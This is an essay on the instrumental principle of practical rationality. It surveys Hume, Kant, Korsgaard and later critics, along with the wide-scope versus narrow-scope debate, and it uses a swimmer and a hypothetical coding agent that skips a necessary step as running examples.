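# The instrumental principle of rationality applied to artificial agents

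## What the instrumental principle says

The instrumental principle is a requirement of practical rationality. Someone violates it if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends some further step, and does not intend that step. Philosophers since Hume and Kant have disagreed about what the principle requires, whether anyone can violate it, and whether anyone has reason to follow it. Nearly all of them were thinking about humans, but the same questions now arise for language models, which companies run as agents that state goals, write plans and work through long tasks. Such an agent can leave out a step listed as necessary in its own plan.

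*The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence* (Brunero 2023) describes a woman who intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that she must register online today, but does not intend to register. She has not forgotten about the form or changed her mind about the race. A comparable case involves a coding agent, a language model that writes and releases software with little supervision. On Wednesday it posts that it will ship a release by Friday and that this requires requesting a review now. It does not request a review and continues tidying the documentation.

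The cases look alike, except that Brunero stipulates what the swimmer intends and believes, while we have only the coding agent's messages and actions. This difference will matter later, but if we assume for now that the agent intends the release and believes what it posted, the definitions below apply to it just as they do to the swimmer.

### Ends, intentions and means-end beliefs

In this debate, an end is something an agent intends to bring about, not just something it wants. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, lists ways people can want something without having it as an end: they hope to get it without trying, think they stand no chance, are too lazy to pursue it, or consider the desire unworthy. The distinction matters because it is normal and harmless to leave some desires unpursued. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, imagines someone who wants to finish a paper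 tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. It isn't irrational for them to pursue only one. It would be irrational to intend both while knowing there is only time for one, or to intend to finish the paper and take no step towards it.

An intention is a commitment to act that settles what one will do and guides further planning. Once the swimmer has decided to race, she stops weighing whether to race and starts planning how to do it. Her means-end belief is that she will race only if she now intends to register. She is means-end incoherent because she intends the end (racing), holds the means-end belief, and does not intend the means (registering), all at the same time.

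Raz shows how odd this is with a short dialogue. A woman has decided to buy a particular car. When asked whether she realises that she cannot buy it without making an offer, she says that of course she does, but that she has no intention of ever making one. We can tell that something is wrong with her without knowing whether the car is a good buy.

### The standard formula

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), the formula on which most writers converge has three conditions. Let E be the end, M the means and t a time. An agent is means-end incoherent at t if, at t, the agent

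- intends to E,
- believes that it will E only if it intends, at t, to M, and
- does not intend to M.

Anyone who meets all three conditions violates some requirement, though philosophers who accept this disagree about which one. A stricter version applies only if the agent refuses to intend M, not if it merely lacks the intention. On that version, a coding agent that considered requesting the review and declined to do so would violate a requirement, but one that never considered it would not.

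The middle condition is a mouthful. Each of its qualifications is there because a simpler wording convicts someone who has done nothing wrong.

**Necessary means.** The instrumental principle requires an agent to intend only the means it believes are necessary to its end. A man who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get him there is not necessarily incoherent if he doesn't intend to fly. He may intend to go by sea because he thinks it is cheaper. Even believing that a means is the most efficient doesn't require him to choose it. Way points out that a traveller from London to Paris may sensibly choose a slower route than flying so that she can visit friends. Similarly, the coding agent would not have to intend to use the human reviewer if it knew that an automated checker could take the reviewer's place. Some philosophers argue that a traveller who knows of two routes and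 intends to take neither still violates the principle, because taking one or the other is itself a necessary means. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, resists this conclusion for cases where the choice can still wait.

**Foreseen side effects.** A dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot pull it without causing pain. Surely she need not intend the pain, because she believes that the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain, so long as she intends to use her instruments. She would be irrational not to intend to use them. This is why the belief has to concern *intending* the means, and not just the means.

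John Broome, whose work shaped much of the modern debate, makes the same correction by requiring two beliefs. As Núñez (2020) explains in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Broome's version requires the agent to intend the means only if she believes both that the end would fail without the means and that the means would not come about unless she intended them. In Broome's example, a traveller has to wake at six to catch a flight to Venice, but a neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning, so he need not intend to wake. Núñez knows of nobody who disputes cases of this kind. Similarly, if the repository automatically requests a review whenever someone submits code, the coding agent need not intend to request one.

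An agent can sometimes rationally intend an end without yet intending the necessary means. A first-year student intends to earn a doctorate and believes that she will one day have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She doesn't intend to submit it yet, but she may reasonably trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. The formula therefore applies only if the agent believes that intending the means *now* is necessary. In one of Raz's everyday examples, he has intended for two weeks to visit a friend in Covent Garden this evening. The visit is two hours away, no route takes more than an hour, and he has not yet considered whether to walk or take the bus.

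Raz's harder example is a smoker who intends to give up. The smoker has tried tapering off and failed, and now believes that stopping outright is the only plan that will work. He has not yet formed the intention to stop outright because he is still working up the courage. Raz holds that he is not, or not yet, irrational. The case counts against any principle that requires an intention as soon as one believes a means is necessary. It counts much less against the formula above, because the smoker presumably thinks that next week would do as well, and if so, he does not believe he must form the intention now.

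Even with "now" in place, the formula can count people as irrational slightly too soon. People need time to adjust their attitudes, and a swimmer who learned of the registration rule two seconds ago has done nothing wrong yet. Brunero therefore allows a grace period, and doubts that anyone could say how long it lasts. To make the example a clear violation, he adds that the swimmer has had both the intention and the belief for quite some time, that other people have pointed out the combination to her, and that registration is about to close.

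A difficulty remains for beliefs that fall short of certainty. Suppose someone believes that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he will not do, but also sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think he can go on intending to arrive on time without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead describing arriving on time as his goal or aim, and no longer something he intends. That keeps the formula intact, but it relies on a fine distinction between intending a thing and merely aiming at it.

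With all the qualifications in place, strict violations may be very rare, as Raz noted. Usually the agent can achieve its end another way, the step will happen anyway, or the agent can take it later. If reviews take a day, for example, the coding agent could request one on Thursday morning and still be in time. An agent that knew this would be coherent in waiting on Wednesday, whatever its message said. Its sentence "this requires requesting a review now" shows a violation only if "now" expresses what the agent believes and isn't just a loose way of writing a plan. Much of what looks like instrumental irrationality, in people as well as artificial agents, is probably delay, forgetting, or an end that the agent has given up.

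### Coherence and reasons

The formula identifies a failure of structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes, whatever they are about. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a man who stakes his life savings on a horse. Most people would consider him substantively irrational, though his beliefs and intentions may fit together perfectly. The entry also explains that judging whether it is sensible for someone to aim at medical school requires knowing her chances, the costs, and whether she would like being a doctor. But we can tell she is incoherent just from knowing that she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it.

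An agent's attitudes do not fit together if it intends to ship the Friday release and believes that it must request a review now to do so, but does not intend to request one. Two colleagues can agree on this even if one thinks the release is overdue and the other thinks it will break the payment system.

Philosophers dispute how deep this division goes. Broome and T. M. Scanlon reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. One argument for doing so is that a woman about to eat fish that, unknown to her, carries salmonella has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet nobody would call her irrational for eating it. Others reply that substantive rationality depends only on reasons available to the agent, and this one is not available to her. A third group tries to explain incoherence in terms of substantive rationality, arguing that whenever attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them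 is unreasonable on its own. Optional ends are a problem for this view. Suppose your reasons permit but do not require you to go for groceries today, and you know that going means getting on your bicycle now. You may reasonably intend to go, reasonably believe that going means getting on the bicycle now, and, since the trip is optional, reasonably not intend to get on it, but the combination is still incoherent. Defenders of the reduction have answers, for instance that adopting the optional end changes your reasons, but the case is a good reason to treat incoherence as a fault in its own right.

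The same division separates "rationally required" from "ought". What an agent ought to do depends on its reasons, which can differ from what coherence requires. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin is coherent in intending to mix its contents with tonic, though on many views she has no reason to do so. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and knows that he must intend to press a certain button to start it, becomes coherent by intending to press it, but hardly anyone would conclude that he ought to.

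Way shows the problem with a principle that ignores this difference. On such a principle, if you intend an end and believe a means is necessary for it, you ought to take the means. If a student intends to pass a class and believes she can pass only by cheating, it follows that she ought to cheat, and that she made this true simply by intending to pass. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Attempts to avoid it led to much of the later debate, including the dispute between a narrow reading of the principle, on which the agent must intend the means, and a wide one, on which she could instead give up the end. Philosophers also disagree about whether the principle has any authority, and Sylvan argues in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that philosophy can do without instrumental rationality.

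### Rival formulations

Sergio Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action* starts from intentional action, the actual pursuit of an end, rather than from intentions. On his theory, an agent is instrumentally irrational, at a minimum, if she knowingly fails to pursue some sufficient means to an end she is pursuing. This approach is attractive for studying software agents because their logs record what they do but not what they intend.

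Brunero objects that the theory applies too late. The swimmer has decided to race but done nothing else, not even packed a bag or looked up directions. She is not yet pursuing anything, but she is already incoherent. Tenenbaum can reply that actions have gaps. Someone baking a cake is still baking it while she checks on the cat, and the swimmer's action may have begun with a gap. Brunero answers that a gap must be followed by some further part of the action, and the swimmer may never do anything toward racing. He proposes counting intentions for the future alongside actions. The coding agent raises the same problem if all it ever contributes to the release is a posted message.

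The shift to sufficient means creates its own problem. Brunero describes Patty, the head of a philosophy department, who is trying to get permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it and instead lobbies committees, unsure whether that will succeed. She seems entirely rational, even though she rejects the only means she knows to be sufficient. Tenenbaum could reply that her end is now *trying* to get a hire, for which lobbying does suffice. In Brunero's second version, the sufficient means is to walk over to the mathematics building and pick up some paperwork, but Patty won't go because she has a phobia of the building. Redescribing her end as trying would wrongly excuse her here too. This seems a real weakness, because distinguishing the two cases requires judging whether her reasons for refusing are good, which is a question about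 substantive rationality.

*The Instrumental Rule (2020)* departs further from the formula. It holds that the rule is to take means that actually suffice for one's end, and that the usual reading, on which one must intend the means one believes necessary, is mistaken. The two readings can give different verdicts when beliefs are false. A swimmer who tries to enter a race by carefully registering on last year's website has met the standard requirement, but she has broken this rule because her registration won't get her into the race. The rule captures a sense in which her effort failed, but it makes her success depend on facts outside her mind, so it doesn't measure the coherence of her attitudes.

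### How expected-utility theory differs

Economists and computer scientists usually mean something else again by instrumental rationality. In expected-utility theory an agent has a ranking of outcomes, which a utility function *U* expresses in numbers, and a probability for each outcome *o* given each act *A*. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* | *A*) × U(*o*)

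Way presents the theory as a development of the older idea that ends are the objects of desire. The theory has its own coherence requirements, such as the ban on preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But it has no counterpart to the commitment that an intention involves, because nothing in the formula marks one outcome as the one the agent has settled on.

A person can therefore meet one of the two standards while violating the other. Suppose the swimmer assigns a value of 10 to racing, −12 to filling in the tedious form, and 0 to an evening at home. Registering and racing comes to −2, so staying at home maximizes her expected utility. If she leaves the form alone but still intends to race, she follows expected-utility theory but is means-end incoherent. Registering and swimming would make her coherent, but that act has the lower expected utility.

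The coding agent's ranking of outcomes therefore does not show that it has an end. A model might pick "the release ships on Friday" over every alternative that a researcher offers without ever having settled on shipping anything. Its failure to request a review would then break no instrumental requirement, because the requirement depends on an intention to ship, which the model would lack.

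## Whether the principle can be broken, from Hume and Kant to Korsgaard

The swimmer's friends might refuse to believe that she intends to race, because if she did, she would have filled in the form by now. They could be right about her. But if this reasoning held in every case, nobody would ever intend an end, see what it requires and fail to do it, so the instrumental principle would forbid nothing. Hume's psychology comes close to implying that such failures never happen, and Kant seems at first to assert it outright in his best-known sentence about means and ends.

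### Mistakes about means

David Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. This is a stranger claim than the one many philosophers credit him with, that practical reason consists only in taking the means to one's ends. On his account, reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects, and neither produces action by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The impulse to act begins with the prospect of pleasure or pain from some object, and it spreads to the object's causes and effects as we learn of them. Reason directs this impulse but does not produce it, which is why Hume calls reason "the slave of the passions".

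Hume also argues that a passion cannot conflict with reason. A belief can misrepresent the world, but anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, represents nothing and so cannot contradict the truth. Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, and when someone acting on it chooses means that won't achieve the end because he has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases, he adds, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable. Hence his notorious remark that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason.

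On Hume's account, nobody goes on choosing a means they clearly see is useless. Choosing insufficient means sounds like a breach of an instrumental norm, but Hume thinks that correcting the person's judgment is enough to end it. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious stops longing for it once he learns otherwise. If he wills an action purely as a means, he becomes indifferent to it once he learns that it won't work. Hume writes that the passions yield "without any opposition".

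Hume's account is less complete for the swimmer, who neglects a means she knows to be necessary. Here he has only the claim that desire spreads from ends to their causes, and he doesn't claim that the resulting desire always prevails. He observes that people often knowingly act against their interest because some other passion is stronger, but he has no grounds for calling them irrational when they do.

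Scholars disagree about whether this leaves room for an instrumental norm. The Kantian philosopher Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that it leaves none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram as also defending this sceptical reading, and Kieran Setiya as opposing it. The text makes it difficult to treat Hume as the founder of instrumentalism. On the usual "Humean" theory, we ought to do whatever would best satisfy our strongest desires, so a man who knowingly ruins himself against those desires does what he ought not to do, yet Hume declines to condemn him. Sylvan, citing Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, also notes that philosophers may be wrong to attribute the view to Hume. This section of the *Treatise* seems to support the sceptical reading better.

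Whatever Hume meant, false belief is a poor test of instrumental irrationality. Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. Instead, he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. He has made no mistake about causes, yet he is clearly instrumentally irrational. Rage, grief or depression can also make people instrumentally irrational without changing their beliefs. The test also wrongly counts some people as irrational, such as the woman who mistook petrol for gin, whose attitudes were coherent although her belief was false.

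A defender of Hume could reply that a stronger desire has outweighed the singing man's desire to live. That may be true, but he may still intend to live. If we explain action only by the strength of passions, we cannot describe someone who has settled on an end but is failing to pursue it.

### What willing an end contains

Kant can describe such a person, because by willing an end he means something closer to intending it than to desiring it. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he contrasts things in nature, which merely follow laws, with rational beings, who can act on their idea of a law. Humans do this imperfectly. We can recognise that an action is good and still not do it, so for us principles of reason are imperatives, or commands containing an "ought". A holy will, such as God's, would be subject to the same laws, but "ought" would not apply to it because it would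 already will whatever they require.

Kant distinguishes categorical imperatives, which command an action whatever one's aims, from hypothetical imperatives, which present an action as necessary for something that one wills or might will. A hypothetical imperative can hold whether or not the end is good. Kant writes that a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing him are of equal worth in so far as each set serves its purpose perfectly.

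Kant thinks the question of how a hypothetical imperative can bind anyone hardly needs discussion. Whoever wills the end, he writes, also wills the indispensable means within his control, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that it follows from the concepts involved, because to will something as one's own effect is already to think of oneself as its cause, and so as using means. His example is bisecting a line. We need geometry to discover that this requires drawing two arcs from the endpoints, and Kant doesn't consider geometry analytic. But if someone knows that only this procedure works, and completely wills the result, it follows from those facts alone that she wills to draw the arcs.

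The analysis works only for ends that are definite enough to have necessary means. Kant observes that everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say what happiness would consist in. Wealth might bring envy, and a long life might be a long misery. We can recommend thrift or politeness from experience, but reason cannot strictly require them as means to happiness. By the same reasoning, a person whose end is vague enough has no definite way to violate the principle.

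On Kant's account, the principle can be broken only because of the proviso about reason's influence. Without it, Kant would be agreeing with the swimmer's friends that anyone who doesn't will the means doesn't will the end. Nobody could then disobey a hypothetical imperative, yet Kant holds that imperatives are for wills that might not comply. The proviso limits the claim to people whom reason governs, so others can will the end, know the means and still fail to will them.

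Most interpreters therefore take Kant to mean that if one wills the end, rationality requires one to will the means. *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* (Lee, 2018) challenges this consensus, and Kant did leave room for doubt. A few lines later he drops the proviso and writes of someone who "completely" wills the effect. "Completely" may stand in for the proviso, or it may mean that a person who neglects the means never quite willed the end. Korsgaard adds a smaller correction, that Kant should have written of means the agent *believes* to be necessary, since nobody is incoherent for neglecting a means she has never heard of.

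The proviso keeps violation possible, but with it included, Kant's proposition is analytic only if we already grant that reason favours taking the means, which is what needed explaining. Analysing the concept of willing may show why people who will ends normally will the means as well, but it doesn't show that someone who wills an end without willing the means has gone against reason, as opposed to being unusual.

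### Willing as commitment

Korsgaard tries to supply the explanation by eliminating the alternatives. She starts from the condition that a principle can guide someone only if she is able not to follow it. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) explains that being practically irrational means violating a principle by one's own lights. A man who mistakes white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives to it does the wrong thing, but he isn't irrational, because his action makes perfect sense given what he believes. If nobody can violate a principle by their own lights, the principle merely describes the effect that certain judgments have on the will.

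This condition rules out what Korsgaard calls the empiricist account, on which people are in fact motivated to take the means to what they want. Suppose a woman's end is whatever she in fact pursues. If she doesn't take the means to some supposed end, either it wasn't her end or she misjudged the means, and in both cases she hasn't failed by her own standards. Telling her that she ought to see a dentist about her tooth would then be predicting that she would go if she understood what the visit would do for her, rather than advising her to go.

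A subtler empiricist could identify a person's ends with her strongest desires and allow that she sometimes acts on weaker ones. She could then fail to pursue her ends, but the empiricist would have to explain why she ought to act on her strongest desire. Korsgaard makes a related point against the view that rationality consists in maximizing the satisfaction of one's desires. A desire's strength gives it provisional weight, but anyone who recommends suppressing a strong desire to increase total satisfaction is relying on a conception of what is good for the person, which the desires alone don't supply. This seems right, and it means that an empiricist who wants to allow for failure has to add a norm.

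Rationalists hold that we ought to take the means to our ends, and that this is true independently of what anyone wills. People can violate such a requirement, but Korsgaard objects that its truth doesn't explain why it binds the person who learns of it. Someone could accept it as one more fact about the world and still wonder what it has to do with her. Korsgaard finds this "dogmatic rationalist" view in Kant's *Groundwork*, where, on her reading, we should obey hypothetical imperatives simply because a perfectly rational agent would act as they direct. She concludes that rationalists cannot explain how the principle motivates us, and that empiricists cannot explain how it guides us.

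Korsgaard concludes that the norm must already be present in the act of willing. "Willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end", she writes, and she describes this commitment as giving oneself a law that prescribes both the end and its means. The swimmer can break this law because willing consists in having the commitment, and she may have it without honouring it. She also cannot treat the requirement as someone else's, since she imposed it on herself.

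Violating the instrumental principle requires only a gap between having an end and pursuing it, and a settled plan already creates one. The swimmer can decide to race and arrange her week around it without legislating anything. The argument against the empiricist therefore supports distinguishing intention from pursuit, but the case for self-legislation depends almost entirely on the objection to rationalism.

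Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, attacks the idea of self-legislation. He agrees with Korsgaard that rational agents have a capacity for choice in addition to their beliefs and desires, but he denies that choosing an end means endorsing it. A teacher may skip his class to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term without accepting that the pleasure gives him any reason to go. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgment akrasia, and people can be very good at it, as Wallace illustrates with procrastination. A skilled procrastinator takes suitable means to an end, and could also fail to take them, without having laid down a law in favour of that end.

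Korsgaard explains akrasia as making an exception of the moment or the case. Wallace answers with a dilemma. If making an exception means endorsing a principle that permits giving in to temptation here, the teacher isn't acting against his judgment. If it means knowingly violating a principle he accepts, then his choice to go to the beach didn't contain the law that Korsgaard says every choice contains.

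Korsgaard also argues that without a general law, nothing would distinguish an agent's choice from a desire that happens to push her. An agent can fail to follow through on a choice, and there must be a standard she then fails to meet. Wallace grants that failure must be possible, but replies that a plan such as "stop at a café to rest my feet" already provides a standard. A walker who adopts that plan can fail to carry it out whether or not she thinks it is a good one. Wallace's reply seems more convincing than Korsgaard's argument.

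Korsgaard's other defence of the principle concerns agency as a whole. If timidity, idleness or depression always derailed someone, she would never really will an end. Her desires would control her one after another, and no agent would exist apart from them. Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver reply that this gives her a reason to follow the principle often enough to remain an agent, but not on every occasion. The swimmer, for example, can skip one registration form and still be an agent.

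### Whether the principle can stand alone

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* makes a more ambitious claim that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some principles direct us to adopt certain ends. Korsgaard reasons that my willing an end gives me a reason to take the means only if I treat my willing it as making the end in some sense good. If I saw nothing good about the end, I would have no reason to take the means. She traces both the instrumental principle and the moral law to the self-government of a rational agent. If she is right, the many people who accept instrumental reason but doubt that morality has any rational authority are being inconsistent.

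Korsgaard's argument works best against the view that the principle passes reasons from ends to means. On that view, if there were never a reason for any end, there would be no reasons to pass to the means, and a world with no other principle would contain no practical reasons at all. The argument works much less well against a principle that only prohibits means-end incoherence, because someone can be incoherent about a pointless end as easily as a worthwhile one. Korsgaard also concludes more than her argument supports. The swimmer may have to see something good in racing before she can take her own decision seriously, but it doesn't follow that reason requires anyone to adopt any particular end.

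Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, objects on Kant's behalf. Kant held that hypothetical imperatives are analytic and the categorical imperative synthetic, and Kong argues that this division makes no sense if both kinds get their authority from the same self-legislation. Kong also discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who adopts the end of killing someone. On Korsgaard's account, as Kong reads it, the Mafioso wills his maxim as a universal law just by willing the end, and must therefore give the end up. That result is welcome, but it fails to separate the criticism that he is an incompetent killer if he will not load his gun from the criticism that he is a murderer if he does. We want to make the first criticism without relying on the second, and Kant's remark about the doctor and the poisoner suggests that he wanted this too.

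Kong proposes that instrumental reasoning has its own standards, sound knowledge of the world and practical effectiveness, and that moral criticism of it comes from outside. This is closer to Kant's text. But the singing man in the burning hotel has all the knowledge he needs, so he fails only the standard of effectiveness. We can still ask, as Korsgaard does, why that standard has authority over him, even if we don't accept her answer.

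### Who has to be able to fail

The demand that norms be breakable sounds obvious until one asks who has to be able to break them. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separates three versions of it, which Fix, in *The Error Condition*, sets out with care:

- **Logical.** An agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it if she did it.
- **Weak.** In addition, she must be able to do that action, for whatever reason, including a mistaken belief.
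- **Strong.** In addition, her doing it must be a genuinely practical error, one that doesn't derive from a defect in her theoretical reasoning.

Korsgaard needs the strong version because she counts the man with the glass of vinegar as merely mistaken. Lavin rejects it, partly because it excludes perfect rationality. An agent who only ever acted correctly could not err, so she would be subject to no principles and would have nothing to be perfect at. Kant is arguably on Lavin's side here, since Kant's holy will is subject to the same laws as ours and lacks only the imperatives. Kant thus requires that someone be able to disobey an *imperative*, and Korsgaard extends the requirement to norms in general.

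Lavin's other argument uses Korsgaard's own theory against her. Korsgaard holds that agents are committed to the instrumental principle because being able to act consists partly in being able to follow it. But if being subject to a principle also requires being able to violate it, then being able to act consists just as much in being able to violate the instrumental principle. The nature of agency would then no longer favour following the principle over breaking it.

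Fix replies that violating a principle isn't something we have a capacity to do. A child who adds 36 and 18 and gets 54 has exercised her capacity to add. If she gets 2, she has exercised the same capacity badly, rather than a second capacity for adding wrongly. So an agent's nature can set a standard that she sometimes fails to meet, without equally committing her to failing. Fix thinks that Lavin's preferred logical version makes the same mistake as the others, because it still treats deviating as something that some possible agent does. The reply seems to answer Lavin's second ground, though the perfect agent is still a good reason to doubt the strong version.

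If Hume meant that a person's ends are by definition whatever she pursues, then no action by anyone could violate the principle, and even the logical version disqualifies it as a norm. Korsgaard's case against that kind of empiricist survives Lavin's criticism. If Hume was instead only generalising about human psychology, some other creature might see the means to its end clearly and not be moved to take them. On the logical version, the principle could then be a norm for humans even if no human ever broke it. Unlike the strong version, the logical version would also let the principle apply to a program that could never skip a necessary step.

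### Whether anyone ever does fail

Finlay (2009), in *Against All Reason*, asks whether any version of the principle describes something that agents can violate and can also reasonably be expected to do. He is answering a rationalist argument against desire-based theories. Rationalists argue that the norm of taking the means to one's ends applies whatever one desires, so it cannot depend on any particular desire. They conclude that anyone who accepts it has accepted one norm that is independent of desire, and has no principled reason to refuse others. Finlay responds by giving up the norm. He examines the versions offered by Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard, and concludes that some can reasonably be expected of agents and others can be violated, but none meets both conditions.

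The swimmer example illustrates the dilemma that making the norm more reasonable also makes it harder to imagine anyone breaking it. If her "ends" include everything she would like to happen, she can easily violate the norm by wanting to race and not registering, but nobody could reasonably expect her to take the means to everything she would like. If her "ends" include only what she is wholeheartedly committed to, we can reasonably expect her to register, but if she doesn't, we have grounds to doubt the commitment.

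Escaping the dilemma requires a state that is firmer than a wish but can survive a failure to act. Suppose the swimmer has turned down dinner tonight because of the race, set an alarm for five and arranged a lift to the pool. She has the registration page open but keeps leaving it blank because forms fill her with dread. Her friends can still insist that she doesn't *really* intend to race, but then her other arrangements make no sense, and their claim starts to look like a stipulation about the word "intend". Finlay could answer that her intention is already fading, or that she half believes someone will let her swim anyway. Many real cases are probably like that, but it is hard to see why all of them must be.

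Finlay proposes that each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means, with no general norm underlying these requirements. This blocks the rationalists' argument, but it seems less able to explain what is wrong with a swimmer who still intends to race although she dreads the form more than she wants to swim.

### Why the principle cannot be one more end

A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests another way to defend the principle. Achilles wants a Tortoise to accept the conclusion of a valid argument. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but declines to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds the premise that if the first two premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants that as well and still declines.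 Adding more premises does not help, because the Tortoise will not apply the rule that leads from premises to conclusion. *Constructivism and particularism* treats seeing that a rule of inference is valid and reasoning with the rule as different cognitive operations, a distinction that Achilles misses.

In the practical version, a man has an end and believes that a certain means to it is necessary, but he doesn't intend the means because he doesn't apply instrumental rationality to his ends. We might try to help by giving him the further end of being instrumentally rational, but he won't apply instrumental rationality to that end either.

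Peter Railton used this regress in 1997 to answer a sceptic who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Railton argues that the sceptic is asking whether complying would serve her ends, so she is already committed to instrumental rationality. He adds that she cannot dismiss that commitment as just another of her ends, because the regress shows that it isn't one. Ralph Wedgwood's work suggests a reply. The sceptic can regard instrumental rationality as a capacity she has and ask why she should exercise it, since having a capacity doesn't settle whether one ought to use it.

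James Dreier went further in 2001, arguing that we could never give a reason to someone who refused to reason from ends to means, just as Achilles can never give the Tortoise a reason to believe anything by getting him to accept premises. Dreier infers that accepting instrumental rationality is a precondition of being receptive to reasons, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a person might need to accept instrumental rationality in order to respond to any reason and still have reasons of many kinds. Troy Jollimore's discussion of the original puzzle supports this objection, since good evidence for a conclusion may give the Tortoise a reason to believe it even if he refuses to draw it.

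Railton and Dreier also have trouble with ordinary lapses. The Tortoise always refuses, but the swimmer sets her alarm, arranges her lift and balks only at one form, so she is plainly receptive to reasons. Arguing that a creature who never took means to its ends could not have reasons, or could not even ask for them, does not explain her one omission. Korsgaard's argument about the disappearance of the agent had much the same problem.

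Korsgaard returned to the regress in 2009 to argue against rationalists who treat the instrumental requirement as a normative fact. If an agent asks why she ought to apply that fact to her actions, a rationalist can only cite another fact, that she ought to apply the first one, and she can ask the same question again. The rationalist's best reply is that the agent hasn't understood the "ought". A normative fact requires one to act, so someone who accepts that she ought to take the means has no further question about why she should act accordingly. Korsgaard may find that answer too quick, but she needs a very similar one. A swimmer who admits that she committed herself to racing can still ask why she ought to honour the commitment, and if Korsgaard replies that anyone who asks this hasn't understood what a commitment is, she is giving the rationalist's answer.

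## Wide scope and narrow scope, 1973 to today

A swimmer who intends to race but won't fill in the registration form violates the instrumental principle. Philosophers who accept this disagree about what she must do to correct it. Some think she must intend to register. Others think she must only stop holding that combination of attitudes, which she could also do by giving up the race. The difference hardly matters in her case, but it matters a good deal when the end is wicked or the agent can't give it up.

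### The two readings

The everyday statement of the principle, "if you intend the end, you are required to intend the means", doesn't settle how much of the sentence "required" governs. Let P stand for "the agent intends the end and holds the means-end belief", and Q for "the agent intends the means". Let O(X) mean that the agent is required to make X true. The two readings are then:

- Narrow scope: P → O(Q)
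- Wide scope: O(P → Q)

On the narrow reading, only agents who have the end and the belief are required to intend the means. On the wide reading, every agent is always under the same requirement, and only its content is conditional. Schroeder (2005) points out in *The Hypothetical Imperative?* that the readings therefore differ on whom the principle applies to as well as what it requires.

The arrow in O(P → Q) is the material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. So O(P → Q) forbids only P without Q. Some philosophers of language deny that English sentences of the form "if you do this, you ought to do that" have this wide meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that defenders of the wide reading can grant the point, because they can state their requirement without an "if", as a ban on a combination of attitudes.

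An agent can be under the wide requirement, O(P → Q), and have the end and the means-end belief, P, without being required to intend the means, O(Q). Counting the possible combinations of attitudes shows why. The intention to achieve the end, the means-end belief and the intention to take the means can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The wide requirement rules out only the one in which the first two are present and the third is missing. For O(Q) to be true, the requirement would have to rule out all four combinations that lack the intention to take the means, but it permits three of them.

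Philosophers call the mistaken inference from O(P → Q) and P to O(Q) "factual detachment". Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, compares it with a well-known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. It doesn't follow from Tom's being a bachelor that he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married. O(Q) does follow if the agent is *required* to have the end and the belief, so that O(P) is true as well, because the only permitted combination left includes the intention to take the means. Critics of the wide reading have used this inference.

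On the narrow reading no special rule is needed. P → O(Q) and P give O(Q) by ordinary logic.

### What the coding agent has to do

The coding agent intends to release on Friday and believes that this requires it to intend now to request a review, but it doesn't intend to request one. On the narrow-scope reading, it is required to intend to request the review. On the wide-scope reading, it is required to give up its intention to release on Friday, give up its belief about the review, or form the intention to request the review, and the principle doesn't specify which.

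| What the coding agent does next | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention to request the review | Complies | Complies |
| Gives up the Friday release | No longer under the requirement | Complies |
| Stops believing that it must intend the review now | No longer under the requirement | Complies |
| Changes nothing | Violates | Violates |

The narrow reading does not forbid the agent to give up the release, and an agent that does so is no longer required to intend the review. It escapes the requirement without satisfying it, much as a driver who sells her car no longer has to insure it. On the wide reading, giving up the release fully satisfies the principle. Whether an artificial agent may give up a goal just to escape the requirement is a further question.

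### The tyrant and his rival

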